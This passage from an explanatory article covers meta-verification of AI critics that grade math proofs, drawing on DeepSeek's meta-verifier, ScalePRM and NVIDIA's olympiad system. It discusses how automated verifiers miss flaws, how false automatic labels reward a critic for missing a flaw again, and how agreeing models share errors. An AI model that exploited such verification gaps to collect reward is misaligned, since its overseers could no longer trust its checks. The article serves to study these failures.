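| School math | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
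| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |
| Picture puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |

Accuracy rose at each level, and participants usually took no more time per question, but those at higher levels could draw on more of other people's work. Compared with a vote that took similar effort, critiquing critiques raised accuracy by at most four percentage points, or fewer than three questions out of 64. The participants also had to answer the question, which is harder than confirming a stated flaw, so the experiment tests DeepSeek's claim only indirectly.

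Critiquing critiques mostly did not help the language models that Wen and colleagues tested. When Qwen2.5-14B saw one right answer and one wrong one, it chose the right answer 55.5% of the time. When it critiqued critiques of the answers, the figure was 55.7%. The earlier finding that InternLM2-20B could score answers but not critiques also suggests that checking a critique isn't automatically easier for a model than checking an answer. Both models are older and fairly small, and neither had DeepSeek's special training for the task.

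The strongest evidence that a model can check critiques reliably comes from Kong and colleagues' automatic grader, which nearly always agreed with experts. But it worked from the experts' notes, while DeepSeek's meta-verifier has to examine the proof itself. Using expert notes avoids an endless series of models checking other models, because the final standard comes from people, but it requires experts to read every proof used in training.

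A fixed rule can also stop it. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, the critic marks an error in an image with a box, and a program compares that box with a reference box by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. The critics learned about as well from this rule as from a model that checked written explanations, and the rule was almost a thousand times faster to compute. The rule works because an error in an image has a location. However, a box can't explain what is wrong, and someone still has to provide the reference boxes.

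### Flaws that no critique mentions

Confirming the flaws that a critique states doesn't catch the flaws it misses. The instructions for DeepSeek's meta-verifier require it to treat an analysis that reports no errors as reasonable, even when the proof has obvious errors. In training, the experts' score discourages such misses, because a critic that accepts a fatally flawed proof gets a score reward of 0.

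In its last two rounds of training, DeepSeek replaced expert scores with automatic labels. The critic analyzed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the analyses that reported flaws. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no flaws in any analysis, the proof received a 1. DeepSeek discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

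A flaw that every analysis misses therefore produces a false label, and the critic then earns full reward for missing it again. More analyses reduce this risk if their mistakes are independent. If each one has a 20% chance of catching a flaw, the chance that 16 all miss it is about 3%. But if the critic doesn't understand the mathematics, all 16 may miss it for the same reason. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they don't give the rate of agreement.

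*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen3-32B to prepare training data for critics of math solutions. The model judged each step of a solution, then reviewed its own judgment for missed mistakes as well as false objections. The researchers compared this with generating 16 judgments and taking a vote. They trained some critics only to label each step and others to explain the labels too.

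The table shows the critics' scores on ProcessBench, where they have to find the first wrong step.

| Source of the training data | Labels only | Labels with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One judgment | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Vote on the overall verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the overall verdict, then review | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Voting helped more than reviewing. Reviewing after a vote on the verdict raised one critic's score by 0.3 points and lowered the other's by 1.3. The review may work better with a stronger model, since the model has to find flaws it has just missed.

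Critics that explained their labels were worse at locating errors than critics that gave only labels, but they were more useful for training. Rahman and colleagues used both kinds to reward a small model for solving math problems. The model averaged 47.4% on six tests with the critic that explained its labels and 44.1% with the one that didn't.

### NVIDIA's olympiad system

NVIDIA's system for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad uses meta-verification in a more limited way. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained two specialized versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model. One learned by imitating 414,890 examples, including 52,016 in which a model checks a critique.

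The other version learned to write proofs by reinforcement learning, with a simplified form of DeepSeek's reward. In DeepSeek's reward, the proof's score counted for 76% and the generator's critique of its own proof for 24%. A wrong proof could therefore still receive 0.24 if the critique correctly reported the flaw, but it received nothing if the critique called the proof correct. NVIDIA removed the self-critique and rewarded only the proof.

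During the competition, the system relied on repeated verdicts instead of meta-verification. Each of the two specialized versions judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks all 16 times. If the system accepted none, it revised the most promising proofs using up to eight critiques of each.

To test this rule, Moshkov and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 grade 300 proofs from practice problems, many of them hard to judge. According to those grades, the rule accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Lowering the requirement to 14 of the 16 judgments raised false acceptances to 17.0% and reduced false rejections to 59.4%.

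Rejecting so many correct proofs does less harm here than in a test, because a rejected proof can still be revised or submitted. A false acceptance ends the search. However, a critique that invents a flaw could lead the generator to change a correct step.

Requiring unanimous verdicts did not remove errors that the models shared. Of the 300 proofs, 25 met this requirement, and the outside models gave full marks to 23 of those 25. Of the other two, one had a minor flaw, and the other relied on an invalid symmetry argument and got no points. The specialized versions and the original model had given both proofs full marks in all 24 judgments.

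At the olympiad, the system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. NVIDIA's critics had estimated about 32 points, as did the outside models that graded the proofs afterwards. The difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where both groups gave more credit than the official graders, who awarded only one point on each.
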